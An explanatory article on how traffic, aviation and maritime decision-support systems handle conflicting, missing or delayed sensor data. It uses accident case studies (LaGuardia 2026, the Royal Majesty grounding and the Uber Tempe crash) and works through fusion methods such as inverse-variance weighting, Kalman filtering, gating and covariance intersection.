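# Machine-learning decision support on conflicting, incomplete or uncertain sensor and traffic data

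## What stands between a sensor reading and a decision?

Machine-learning decision support in traffic management is software that gathers readings from many sensors, estimates what is happening on a road, in a block of airspace or along a shipping lane, and passes the result to a person who has to act. The result may be a picture, a forecast, a warning or a recommended action. Part of the software has learned its task from past examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. The readings are seldom a clean record of the world, because sensors contradict each other, stop reporting or report late, and some of the "readings" are the output of another model. The person who has to act usually sees only the finished result.

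Air traffic controllers work mainly from radar and from transponders, onboard devices that transmit the aircraft's identity and often its position. Software combines successive readings into a track, a running estimate of one object's identity, position and motion. A controller typically has some minutes to resolve a traffic conflict, a predicted loss of safe distance between aircraft, while a pilot who gets a last-resort collision alarm has well under a minute. (Conflicting data, by contrast, are readings of the same thing that cannot all be right.) Ships also carry radar and transponders, and their crews keep a lookout by eye. Large ships turn and stop so slowly that the crew often has to act many minutes before the closest approach. Road managers rarely follow single vehicles. They watch average speeds and counts from roadside detectors and GPS, and they have minutes to respond, while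 a driver nearing a queue has seconds.

### From the road surface to the control room

*Assessing the performance of the SpeedInfo sensor* (Coifman and Kim, 2013) compared inductive loop detectors with a GPS-based feed that ran alongside them for about five months in 2011 on Interstate 71 in Columbus, Ohio. Inductive loops are coils of wire in the pavement that carry a low-voltage alternating current, according to the Federal Highway Administration. A vehicle overhead changes the coil's electrical behaviour, and roadside electronics register the change. A pair of loops can measure speed. If they lie 22 feet apart and a car reaches the second a quarter of a second after the first, the car is travelling at 88 feet per second, or 60 mph. If the recorded time were one hundredth of a second too long, the calculated speed would be about 58 mph. A measurement, such as this speed, is a sensor's value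 for one quantity at one place and time, including any error.

The GPS feed comes from a company, here INRIX, that collects positions from vehicles and phones, computes an average speed for each road segment, and sells one value per segment per minute. On I-71, most segments were between 0.2 and 1.5 miles long.

The next step is cleaning the data. The usual checks listed by the Federal Highway Administration are whether a value lies in a plausible range, whether it repeats too many times in a row, and whether it fits the neighbouring detectors and the preceding period. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where roadside radars are used instead of loops, Barbour, Baroud and colleagues (2024), in *TDOT RDS Data Quality Assurance and High-Resolution Content Enhancement*, found sensors with the two directions of travel swapped and others that mixed slow ramp traffic into the main lanes.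 The project replaced about 30 sensors. It also had to allow for a normal outage rate of 3 to 5%, because a radar reports nothing when no car passes. Based on experience on the same road, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends that developers ideally start building a model only once the field devices produce reliable data.

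Data fusion then combines readings from several sources into one estimate of the state, which is what is there at a given moment. For a motorway, the state might be the speed and density of traffic on every half mile. No sensor measures all of it; a loop, for example, registers nothing of the road between it and the next loop. *Review of Data Fusion Methods for Real-Time and Multi-Sensor Traffic Flow Analysis* (Kashinath, Mostafa and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods by the stage at which they merge data. Software can merge the raw readings, merge features computed from them, or draw a conclusion from each source and merge the conclusions. Many methods weight each source by its precision.

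A forecast projects the estimated state forward in time. On I-24, the forecast is implicit in the speed limits shown on overhead signs, which stand about half a mile apart along 17 miles of road. Lowering a sign's limit to 30 mph amounts to predicting that drivers will meet slow traffic before the next sign. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that sets these limits, which learned by trial and reward in a traffic simulator. Every 30 seconds, it chooses a limit for each of 67 signs, using the speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the detector) at nearby radars and the limit it has just chosen for the next sign down the road. Hand-written rules then correct any choice that breaks the operating requirements.

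The software sets speed limits without an operator approving each one, so this part of the system is automation. For diversion routes and traffic-signal timing, it provides decision support by making recommendations and leaving the decision to a control-room technician, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025). Staff can also come to use the automated part as decision support. Zhang and colleagues found that some control-room staff had begun to treat an odd drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash and point nearby cameras at the location. This was reasonable because the software responded on average within a minute of the start of unusual congestion, while the control room's own log entry came more than nine minutes after the start.

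It is less clear whether the road became safer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% drop in crashes to the system. That figure covers only the times when the signs showed a lowered limit, or would have shown one in the year before they were installed. Crashes at those times fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. At all other times they rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, so the total barely changed, while traffic grew by 6.6%. This before-and-after comparison on one road makes a modest benefit plausible but does not prove it.

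### Three defects in the data

On I-71 on 15 April 2011, after traffic had recovered at about 5:30 p.m., the GPS feed showed two further drops in speed at a spot where the loop detectors showed none. Coifman and Kim suspected that slow vehicles on a parallel ramp had contaminated the feed, but closer analysis did not support this. An operator that afternoon would have had conflicting speed data for the same stretch of road, with no explanation for the difference.

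Two traffic sensors can report different average speeds and both be right. Suppose one car covers a mile at 60 mph and another covers it at 30. The average of the two speeds is 45 mph, but together the cars covered two miles in three minutes of driving, which is 40 mph. Some sensors report the first kind of average and others report the second. Software that treats the difference as an error will change a correct reading.

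Missing data can follow a pattern. Ohio had also bought readings from solar-powered radars on roadside poles, and in May 2011 Coifman and Kim counted 22 long outages among them, 15 of which coincided with bad weather. The readings therefore tended to be missing when the road was wet. Late data are harder to notice, because a value is there and looks current. The GPS feed ran about six minutes behind the loops, long enough for a car at 60 mph to drive six miles. Loop data are delayed too, and *Comparing Speed Data from Stationary Detectors Against Floating-Car Data* puts the average delay in a one-minute loop average at 30 seconds.

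Some values look like measurements but are estimates. The feed on I-71 delivered a speed every minute, but the speed changed only every three to five minutes, and sometimes stayed the same for more than ten. Each value carried a confidence score, and the top score was supposed to mean real-time data from that segment. More than nine in ten values had the top score, and repeated values usually had it too. By 2013 the longest repeats had become rarer, but some feeds still blend live data with estimates. Barbour and colleagues compared the Nashville radars with a commercial feed that mixes live GPS reports with historical averages, and found that when congestion was unexpected, the feed could show typical traffic for more than five minutes before it caught up.

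Imputation fills in a missing reading with an estimated value. The I-24 speed-limit software, for example, interpolates missing radar values before it chooses a limit. Lab-Work's *I-24 MOTION Enables Generative AI for Freeway Operations* (2025) presents a newer technique, a generative model that turns coarse radar readings into a detailed picture of stop-and-go waves. Such estimates are often better than a blank, but they become a problem when they are passed on in the same format as measurements and lose the label that marks them as estimates. Keeping the label is feasible. Highways England's *National Traffic Information Service* lists "measured" data and "elaborated" data, which is computed from other values, as separate publications.

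### How sure is the estimate?

The most common measure of scatter is the standard deviation. Suppose four speed readings from a steady stream of traffic are 53, 59, 61 and 67 mph. Their mean is 60, and they differ from it by 7, 1, 1 and 7. The squares of those differences are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, 5 mph. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of readings fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two, which here means between 50 and 70 mph.

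The scatter in a feed's readings doesn't measure its bias. At one station on I-71, the GPS feed typically read 5 mph above the loop detectors in free-flowing traffic, and a feed can be that far off even when its values hardly vary. Averaging more readings reduces the scatter of the average but not the bias.

Uncertainty about a forecast has two sources, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the data, and a better model would not remove it. For example, speeds at eight o'clock on snowy mornings might vary with a standard deviation of 10 mph because of events nobody can foresee, such as a lorry braking or a driver changing lane. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the model has been trained on only five snowy mornings, its estimate of the average speed has a standard deviation of 10 divided by the square root of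 5, or about 4.5 mph. After 500 snowy mornings, this falls to about 0.45 mph, but the standard deviation of the speeds themselves is still 10 mph.

How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on which data the model gets. In a replay of recorded traffic, Zhang and colleagues gave the same speed-limit program detailed speeds from cameras instead of averaged radar readings, and the share of slowdowns it correctly warned of rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. Some of what had been irreducible noise for the program when it was given only radar averages was information those averages left out.

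A model can also give its uncertainty as a probability, which can be checked against what happens. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives an 80% chance of a queue on 100 occasions, queues should form on about 80 of them. If they form on only 60, the model is overconfident. (For sensors, calibration means adjusting the device until it reads correctly.) A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. If queues form on one morning in ten, a model that gives a 10% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone make a decision.

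For quantities such as travel time, the model may give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it, so if the stated probability is 90%, about 90 of every 100 intervals should. Very wide intervals can meet this target easily, so width matters too. Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage under some conditions. If the intervals contain the true value on 78 of 80 dry mornings and 12 of 20 wet ones, total coverage is 90%, but coverage on wet mornings is 60%. Those may be the mornings when sensors drop out and the operator most needs a reliable range.

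### Misses and false alarms

A warning system has to turn a probability into a yes or a no, and it can err by missing a danger or by warning of one that isn't there. On I-24, Zhang and colleagues counted a miss when a vehicle fell below 30 mph between two signs and the sign before the slowdown had not shown 30. A sign showing 50 mph ahead of a standing queue therefore counted as a miss, although it gave the driver some hint. They counted a false warning when a sign showed 30 and the vehicle never slowed to within 10 mph of that. In morning peaks on 15 weekdays in June 2024, the program missed 11.4% of slowdowns, and 1.6% of its warnings were false.

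Those two percentages have different denominators. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cars are about to meet a queue, and the system warns 90 of them along with 20 of the other 900. It has missed 10% of the cars that needed a warning. Its 20 false alarms are 18% of the 110 warnings, but only 2% of the 900 cars that didn't need one. Either figure could be reported as the false-alarm rate, and the 1.6% on I-24 is a share of warnings.

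The choice of reference data matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues first used an approximate method to score the program against the same radar data that it had used to set the limits, and it appeared to catch 98.0% of slowdowns. Against the far more detailed camera record, it caught 88.6%, and the share of false warnings fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. The radar averages had smoothed over brief slowdowns, so the program could not react to them and the first test could not count them as missed.

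## What has gone wrong when the data were poor?

A warning system can also miss a danger because its data never form a usable track. This happened at LaGuardia Airport in New York on the night of 22 March 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. The airport had a system that merges several kinds of sensor data to warn controllers of such collisions, but it gave no warning. The people in charge also learned of the problem too late or not at all when a cruise ship ran aground in 1995 and when a test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, though those accidents involved other sensors and software.

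### LaGuardia, 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) sets out the sequence almost second by second. Four fire trucks, a tool truck, a stair truck and a police car were waiting to cross runway 4 on their way to an emergency at a terminal. The fire truck that moved to the front had the call sign Truck 1. The times below count back from the collision, at about 11:37:24 p.m.

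| Seconds before collision | Aircraft | Tower, lights and Truck 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | About 5 miles out | Controller clears the aircraft to land |
| 40 | 1.5 nautical miles from the crossing, 400 ft up | Controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 33 | 1.2 nautical miles away, 287 ft up | Red runway entrance lights come on; Truck 1 is standing about 460 ft from the runway |
| 20 | 4,400 ft away, 130 ft up | Controller clears Truck 1 and the vehicles behind it to cross |
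| 17 | 3,700 ft away, 87 ft up | Truck 1's crew repeats the clearance and starts moving |
| 12 | 2,550 ft away, 30 ft up | Controller gives another aircraft an instruction, then tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 7 | Touches down 1,450 ft away | Truck 1 has passed the line where traffic must wait, at 24 mph |
| 4 | Starts braking | Controller repeats the order to stop; Truck 1 is just over 100 ft from the runway at 29 mph |
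| 3 | Still braking | Entrance lights go out |
| 2 | 400 ft away at 122 mph | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph |

The warning system is ASDE-X (Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X). Its surface radar picks up echoes from aircraft and vehicles on the ground. Its multilateration sensors locate a transponder by comparing the times at which its signal reaches several antennas. Other receivers pick up the GPS positions that aircraft and vehicles broadcast. ASDE-X combines all this with data on approaching aircraft to give the tower a single picture. When it detects a possible collision on a runway, it sounds an alarm and marks the display.

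When ASDE-X tracks an aircraft, these sources back each other up. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so ASDE-X could locate them only by radar.

The ASDE-X runway safety system failed to alert in the LaGuardia CRJ collision. A radar echo does not identify the object that produced it, so the software has to decide which new echo continues which old one. To build a track, it needs a run of readings that fit a single object. When two trucks stand close together, their echoes can merge, then separate again when the trucks move apart. The NTSB found that the echoes kept merging and separating, so ASDE-X could not form high-confidence tracks. At the time of the accident, the tower's display showed two targets on the taxiway instead of seven. Neither target crossed onto the runway in a replay of the data, according to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ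 Collision* (2026). The software predicts a collision by comparing two tracks, and here it had only the aircraft's. Designers have a reason to require good tracks, since a system that reacts to every doubtful echo will produce many false alarms.

The same system did switch on the red runway entrance lights, which lie in the taxiway between the waiting line and the runway. ASDE-X turns them on at all equipped crossings when an aircraft is about to land, and turns off each set two to three seconds before the aircraft reaches it. This requires only a good track of the aircraft and no information about the trucks. The simpler function therefore kept working on data too poor for the more sophisticated one.

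The lights were already red when the controller cleared Truck 1 to cross, and the NTSB has not explained why the crew drove on. The lights went out just before the truck entered the runway, as designed. This suits traffic that has waited at the line, but a driver who is already moving could take it as permission to proceed when the aircraft is only seconds away.

It is uncertain whether an alert in the tower would have prevented the collision. At New York's JFK airport in 2023, ASDE-X warned of an airliner crossing in front of another that was accelerating for take-off. The controller cancelled the take-off five seconds later, according to the NTSB. If ASDE-X had raised an alert at LaGuardia the moment Truck 1 moved, and the controller had reacted as fast as the JFK controller, the order to stop would have come about 12 seconds before the collision. The controller's actual first order, given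 without an alert, came about nine seconds before the end of the cockpit recording, AIN reported. Three more seconds might have been enough, but an alert that early is unlikely because the truck was still more than 400 feet from the runway when it started moving. The crew also did not respond to the first order at once. The man operating the truck's water turret told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the radio, but realized it was meant for his crew only when he heard "Truck 1".

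The controller knew that the trucks were waiting, and cleared them to cross about two minutes after clearing the aircraft to land. Poor data on the trucks therefore do not explain the clearance to cross either.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its latest findings are still those in its preliminary report. The final report is due 12 to 24 months after the accident. Several other factors are under investigation. Another transmission on the same frequency blocked the tool truck's first call to the tower, more than a minute and a half before the collision. Only two controllers were on duty, which was normal for the midnight shift. One was coordinating the terminal emergency, so the other was handling both the runway and the ground radio frequencies. The NTSB's chair said in March that nothing pointed to fatigue, and she cautioned against blaming distraction. In August the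 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, found that two controllers had left work an hour early that night, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). Whether their absence made a difference is not yet known.

Ten months before the crash, the FAA's notice *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters* (2025) encouraged airport operators to fit vehicles with the missing equipment, transmitters that broadcast position and call sign. Airports were not required to do this, but they could use federal grants to pay for the equipment. CBS News asked all 35 airports with ASDE-X about their practice for *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*, and 26 replied that they used at least some vehicle transponders. LaGuardia's operator, the Port Authority of New York and New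 Jersey, had begun a trial at Newark in December 2025, and after the crash it decided to equip vehicles at its three major airports. The FAA (2026) announced in May that it would spend $16.5 million on transmitters for about 1,900 of its own vehicles. That programme would not have covered Truck 1, which belonged to the Port Authority.

Transmitters matter even more at airports getting a newer, cheaper system under the FAA's Surface Awareness Initiative. The FAA plans to have it at 220 airports by 2028, and the 100th went into operation in September 2026, according to AirPro News' *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (2026). Its displays do not show vehicles without a transmitter. This gap is bigger than LaGuardia's but more predictable, because controllers can learn that the screen never includes unequipped vehicles, whereas ASDE-X showed some trucks intermittently.

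### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the ship's GPS unit lost its satellite data because the antenna cable had come loose. At 10:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

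Without satellite data, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the present position from the last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for drift from wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) attributes the error to an east-northeasterly wind and sea that slowly pushed the ship off course. The error reached seventeen miles in about 33 hours, so it grew by only roughly half a mile between hourly position checks.

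The GPS unit signalled the change, but to little effect. It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and showed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. The officers knew what these meant and plotted the ship's position from that display every hour, but they testified that they had not seen them. The unit also closed a switch intended for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. It also changed a marker in its data stream from "valid" to "invalid".

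The autopilot's software did not check that marker. Its maker, STN Atlas, expected a GPS unit without satellite data to leave the position fields blank or stop transmitting. Raytheon, which made the GPS unit, had designed it to keep sending positions under the GPS label and mark them as invalid. The data standard both companies used provided for blank fields and status markers. The autopilot therefore treated estimated positions as measured ones, even though both devices were working as designed.

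The autopilot also checked the GPS position against one it calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS unit was using dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. Two sources can confirm each other only to the extent that their errors are independent. The officers' hourly plots on the paper chart were not an independent check either, because the positions came from the GPS unit.

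The ship had independent evidence of its position. Its Loran-C receiver, which works out position from land-based radio stations, showed the correct location after the grounding. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. Someone had also left the depth sounder's alarm at zero, the setting for harbours. At its usual setting of 3 metres, the alarm would have gone off perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding.

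The crew also had evidence from outside the electronics. The chief officer mistook a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, because it appeared when and where he expected that buoy. The echo probably came from a different buoy about 17 miles to the west. On the following watch, the second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights to the side and, later, blue and white water ahead.

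The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation (following a system's output when it is wrong) as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the second officer's inaction, the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system. That design was misleading. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, the main console switched from satellite positions to dead reckoning with no perceptible change in its display.

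### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at 44 mph and was roughly 350 feet from her, far enough to stop.

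The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times. In the last three seconds it changed the classification to bicycle, then to unknown object, and then back to bicycle.

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Calculating a person's direction and speed takes at least two positions, so without that history the software generally predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

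The software did not predict that she would be directly in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The car began to slow and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and hit her at about 39 mph.

The software could have estimated where she was going without being certain what she was. If it had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, they would have shown something moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane.

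The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Four failure modes

Of these systems, only Uber's is known to have used machine learning, which it applied to recognising objects in sensor data. Engineers, not a trained model, chose the rule that discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. The ship's GPS unit and autopilot followed fixed rules. ASDE-X dates from the 2000s, and the NTSB's description of it mentions no learned component. The accidents are therefore weak evidence about how often trained models fail, but better evidence about what happens when a component with poor data passes its output to another component or to a person. Replacing a component with a more accurate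 trained model would not remove that problem.

An alarm stays quiet when the software has checked and found no danger, but also when it has been unable to check. Controllers at LaGuardia had no alert to tell them which applied to the trucks. Most quiet minutes on a runway really are safe, so people learn to trust the silence. The Royal Majesty's officers had similar reason to trust a quiet alarm, because earlier GPS faults had usually made the map jump about and set off the autopilot's alarm. One remedy is a separate indication that the software cannot form a reliable track of something near the runway, although that gives controllers another signal to watch.

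An unannounced fallback occurs when a system replaces a good source with a worse one and its output looks the same. The GPS speed feed in Ohio that repeated old values under its top confidence score was a milder example. After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when the source, its mode or its accuracy changes. It also recommended a failure modes and effects analysis for every installation, which is a part-by-part review of how each part could fail and what would follow. Asking what happens when the GPS unit loses its antenna would probably have exposed the fault on the Royal Majesty.

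A system can lose the history of an object's movements for different reasons, which need different fixes. At LaGuardia, the radar could not supply a continuous record of each truck, and better software might have helped only partly. A transponder on each truck would have attached an identity to every reading. Uber's software had a record of Herzberg's movements but stopped using it, so the fix was to change the program.

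A clean display can also hide weak evidence. At LaGuardia, the display showed only two symbols for seven vehicles. On the Royal Majesty, the radar screen showed the ship on its planned course on a detailed map. The NTSB cited research showing that people diagnosing a problem tend to be swayed by the most prominent cue. While satellite data were missing, the screen continued to show the ship's position as a single point. If the ship could have drifted at up to half a knot in any direction, it could have been anywhere within half a nautical mile of that point after one hour, and anywhere within about 17 nautical miles after 33 hours.

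## How are measurements that disagree combined?

Two detectors measure the speed of the same traffic at the same moment. One reads 50 km/h and the other 80 km/h, and each has errors with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. The standard formula combines the readings into an estimate of 65 km/h with a standard deviation of 3.5 km/h. Neither detector measured that speed, yet the estimate is presented as more certain than either reading. The formula is valid if each detector is right on average, its stated standard deviation is correct, and its errors are independent of the other's. Here at least one of those assumptions is almost certainly false, and the remedy depends on which one.

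### Weighting by precision

Call the readings z₁ and z₂ and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Any weighted average w·z₁ + (1 − w)·z₂ is right on average if both detectors are, so the best weight is the one that leaves the least scatter. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the convenient measure, because the variances of independent errors add up:

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

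This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each reading's weight is therefore proportional to one divided by its variance, which gives the method its name, inverse-variance weighting. Putting this w back into the first formula gives the variance σ² of the result:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

If both detectors have a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the combined estimate is 65 km/h with a variance of 12.5, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 km/h. If the detector reading 80 km/h had a standard deviation of 10 km/h instead, it would get a weight of 0.2, and the estimate would be 56 km/h with a standard deviation of 4.5 km/h.

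The last formula does not contain z₁ or z₂, so the standard deviation would also be 3.5 km/h if the detectors had read 64 and 66. But if the stated errors were correct, the difference between two such readings would have a standard deviation of about 7.1 km/h (the square root of 25 + 25). A gap of 30 km/h is 4.2 times that, and one this large would occur about twice in 100,000 pairs.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a second derivation, which multiplies the two bell curves that describe the readings. The product is another bell curve, with the mean and variance above, times a constant. That constant depends on the gap between the readings, and for 50 and 80 it is about 0.0001 of what it would be if they agreed. The last step rescales the curve so that its probabilities add up to 1, which removes the constant, the only sign that the readings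 conflicted.

### The Kalman filter

Software that follows a moving object has to repeat this combination with every new reading and allow for the object's motion between readings. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does this by alternating between a predict step and an update step.

Suppose the filter estimates that a car is 1,000 metres along a road, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and moving at 20 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. The next reading comes five seconds later. The predict step moves the estimated position forward by 100 metres, to 1,100. Uncertainty in the old position contributes a variance of 100. Uncertainty in the speed contributes another 100, because an error of 2 metres per second becomes 10 metres over five seconds, and variance is the square of that. The filter also adds process noise, here a variance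 of 25, for the braking and accelerating that its simple motion model leaves out. The total variance is 225, which gives a standard deviation of 15 metres.

A radar then measures the car's position as 1,130 metres, with a standard deviation of 20. The update step moves the estimate part of the way towards this reading. The fraction is the Kalman gain, which is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of both variances: 225 / (225 + 400) = 0.36. The new position is 1,100 + 0.36 × 30, or about 1,111 metres, with a standard deviation of 12. This is inverse-variance weighting with the prediction as one of the two sources. The filter also raises its estimate of the speed by about 1 metre per second, although the radar measured only position, because a car that is further along than expected has probably been going faster.

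For a single quantity with mean m and variance P, the whole cycle is:

- Predict: m′ = a·m and P′ = a²·P + Q
- Update: K = P′ / (P′ + R), then m = m′ + K·(z − m′) and P = (1 − K)·P′

Here, a describes how the quantity changes between readings, Q is the process noise, z is the reading and R is its variance. With several quantities, such as position and speed, covariance matrices replace the variances. These tables list each quantity's variance and how the errors in different quantities vary together.

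The formula for P does not contain z either, so the filter's stated certainty is the same whether the reading agrees with the prediction or contradicts it. Bochardt and Uhlmann (2010), in *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing*, attribute such trouble to the assumption that errors are independent, because designers can overstate each sensor's variance to be safe but usually cannot guarantee that errors are unrelated. Engineers often blame the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, but Bochardt and Uhlmann point out that Kalman's original derivation did not need it.

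### When the gap is too large

The simplest safeguard is to test the gap before combining anything. The software squares it and divides by the sum of the two variances, which gives 900 / 50 = 18 for the two speeds. A common limit is 9, equivalent to three standard deviations, which would wrongly flag about 0.3% of sound pairs. Tracking software calls this gating: it ignores any reading that falls outside a gate around the prediction. The radar reading of the car passes easily, since the gap was 30 metres and its expected standard deviation was 25. Bochardt and Uhlmann stress that someone has to choose the limit, because no formula can distinguish a fault from a rare event. (A sender of deliberately false data can also exploit the gate by staying just inside it.)

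With two detectors, the test can show that they conflict but not which one is wrong. A tracking filter compares each reading with its own prediction and rejects any reading outside a range around that prediction, called the gate. This is a mistake when conditions have changed and the reading is correct. Suppose a crash slows traffic from 80 to 50 km/h. The filter predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 5, so it rejects a working detector's correct reading of 50. Each minute without an accepted reading adds process noise to the prediction's variance, which widens the gate. If the variance grows by 16 a minute, the filter rejects four correct readings and accepts the fifth. If it grows by only 1 a minute, the filter rejects the detector's readings for about 50 minutes.

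A softer approach is to use an error model with heavier tails, which gives large errors a small but realistic probability. Under a bell curve, an error of six standard deviations is practically impossible, so the formula puts the true speed between the two readings. If each detector instead works normally 95% of the time and has errors with a standard deviation of 50 km/h the rest of the time, and the only evidence is readings of 50 and 80 km/h, the true speed is probably near one of the readings, with each equally likely. There is only about a 1% chance that both detectors were working normally. The mean is still 65 km/h, but the standard deviation is now 16 km/h.

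That represents the uncertainty much better, although a single mean and standard deviation still describe it poorly. Gammelli and colleagues note that one bell curve spreads probability between two separate possibilities instead of concentrating it on them. A particle filter, which keeps a large set of candidate values, can represent both possibilities but requires more computation.

A third detector usually resolves the disagreement. If it reads 78, the probability that the speed is near 80 rises to about 98%. But if the detectors reading 78 and 80 have the same fault, the heavier-tailed model discards the only correct reading.

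Bochardt and Uhlmann describe a more cautious alternative, covariance union, for cases where one source is wrong and nobody knows which. It chooses a mean u and a variance U large enough to be safe whichever source is right:

U ≥ σ₁² + (u − z₁)² and U ≥ σ₂² + (u − z₂)²

For the two speeds, the smallest covariance union solution is an estimate of u = 65 with variance U = 25 + 15² = 250, or a standard deviation of about 16. The method keeps both readings, but the result may be too imprecise to act on.

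Software can also learn from experience how reliable each source is. When errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two sensors is the sum of their own variances. Three sensors therefore give three equations for three unknowns. If the differences between sensors 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 have variances of 125, 50 and 125, the sensors' own variances must be 25, 100 and 25. Two sensors give only one equation for two unknowns, so their disagreements cannot show which is the noisier. (Neural networks can learn the weighting from examples instead.)

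This method can give the most useful sensor too little weight. Suppose all three sensors have an error variance of 100, but 75 of that variance in sensors 1 and 3 comes from a shared cause, such as the same map error. The shared part cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from the other, so the two sensors seem to agree closely. The equations then give variances of 25, 175 and 25 for sensors 1, 2 and 3. Sensor 2, the only one with independent errors, gets 7% of the weight, when the best weight would be 47%.

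*A Possibilistic Framework for Sensor Fusion with Monitoring of Sensor Reliability*, by Lohweg, Voth and Glock, presents a fusion algorithm modelled on how groups of people reach decisions and uses it to discount defective sensors on a banknote printing machine. This works when most of the sensors are working properly, but any method that judges a sensor by its agreement with the others will also discount one that is right when the rest are wrong.

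### Counting the same evidence twice

Sources that share an origin also make the result look too certain. If two websites republish the same GPS speed of 80 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5, inverse-variance weighting treats them as two measurements and reduces the standard deviation to 3.5, although the second copy adds no information. Ten copies reduce it to 1.6. If a loop detector with the same standard deviation reads 50, counting the GPS speed twice raises the combined speed from 65 to 70. A feed that repeats an old value each minute, as the one in Ohio did, has the same effect if the software counts each repeat as a new reading.

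Measurements often share an origin in less obvious ways. On the Royal Majesty, the two positions that the autopilot compared came from the same compass and speed log. Bochardt and Uhlmann point out that temperature and vibration make a sensor's successive errors similar, and that the approximate formulas used to convert several radars' readings to the same map can also introduce shared errors. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that observations are routinely not independent when several robots or vehicles observe the same world.

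The software could correct for related errors if the strength of their correlation were known. The average of two sources, each with a standard deviation of 5, has a variance of 12.5 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. At ρ = 0.5 the standard deviation of the average is 4.3, and at ρ = 1 it is 5. But a designer rarely knows ρ, and when the sources estimate several quantities, the designer can't safely overestimate the correlation between them the way one can overestimate a variance.

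Covariance intersection avoids the problem by giving a result that is safe for every possible correlation. If the sources report means a and b with covariance matrices A and B, the combined mean c and covariance C are

C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes C smallest. The only difference from inverse-variance weighting is that the two weights ω and 1 − ω add up to 1, so the same evidence cannot count twice. For the two speeds, 1/σ² = ω/25 + (1 − ω)/25 = 1/25, so the standard deviation stays at 5 whatever ω is. With ω at one half, the mean is 65.

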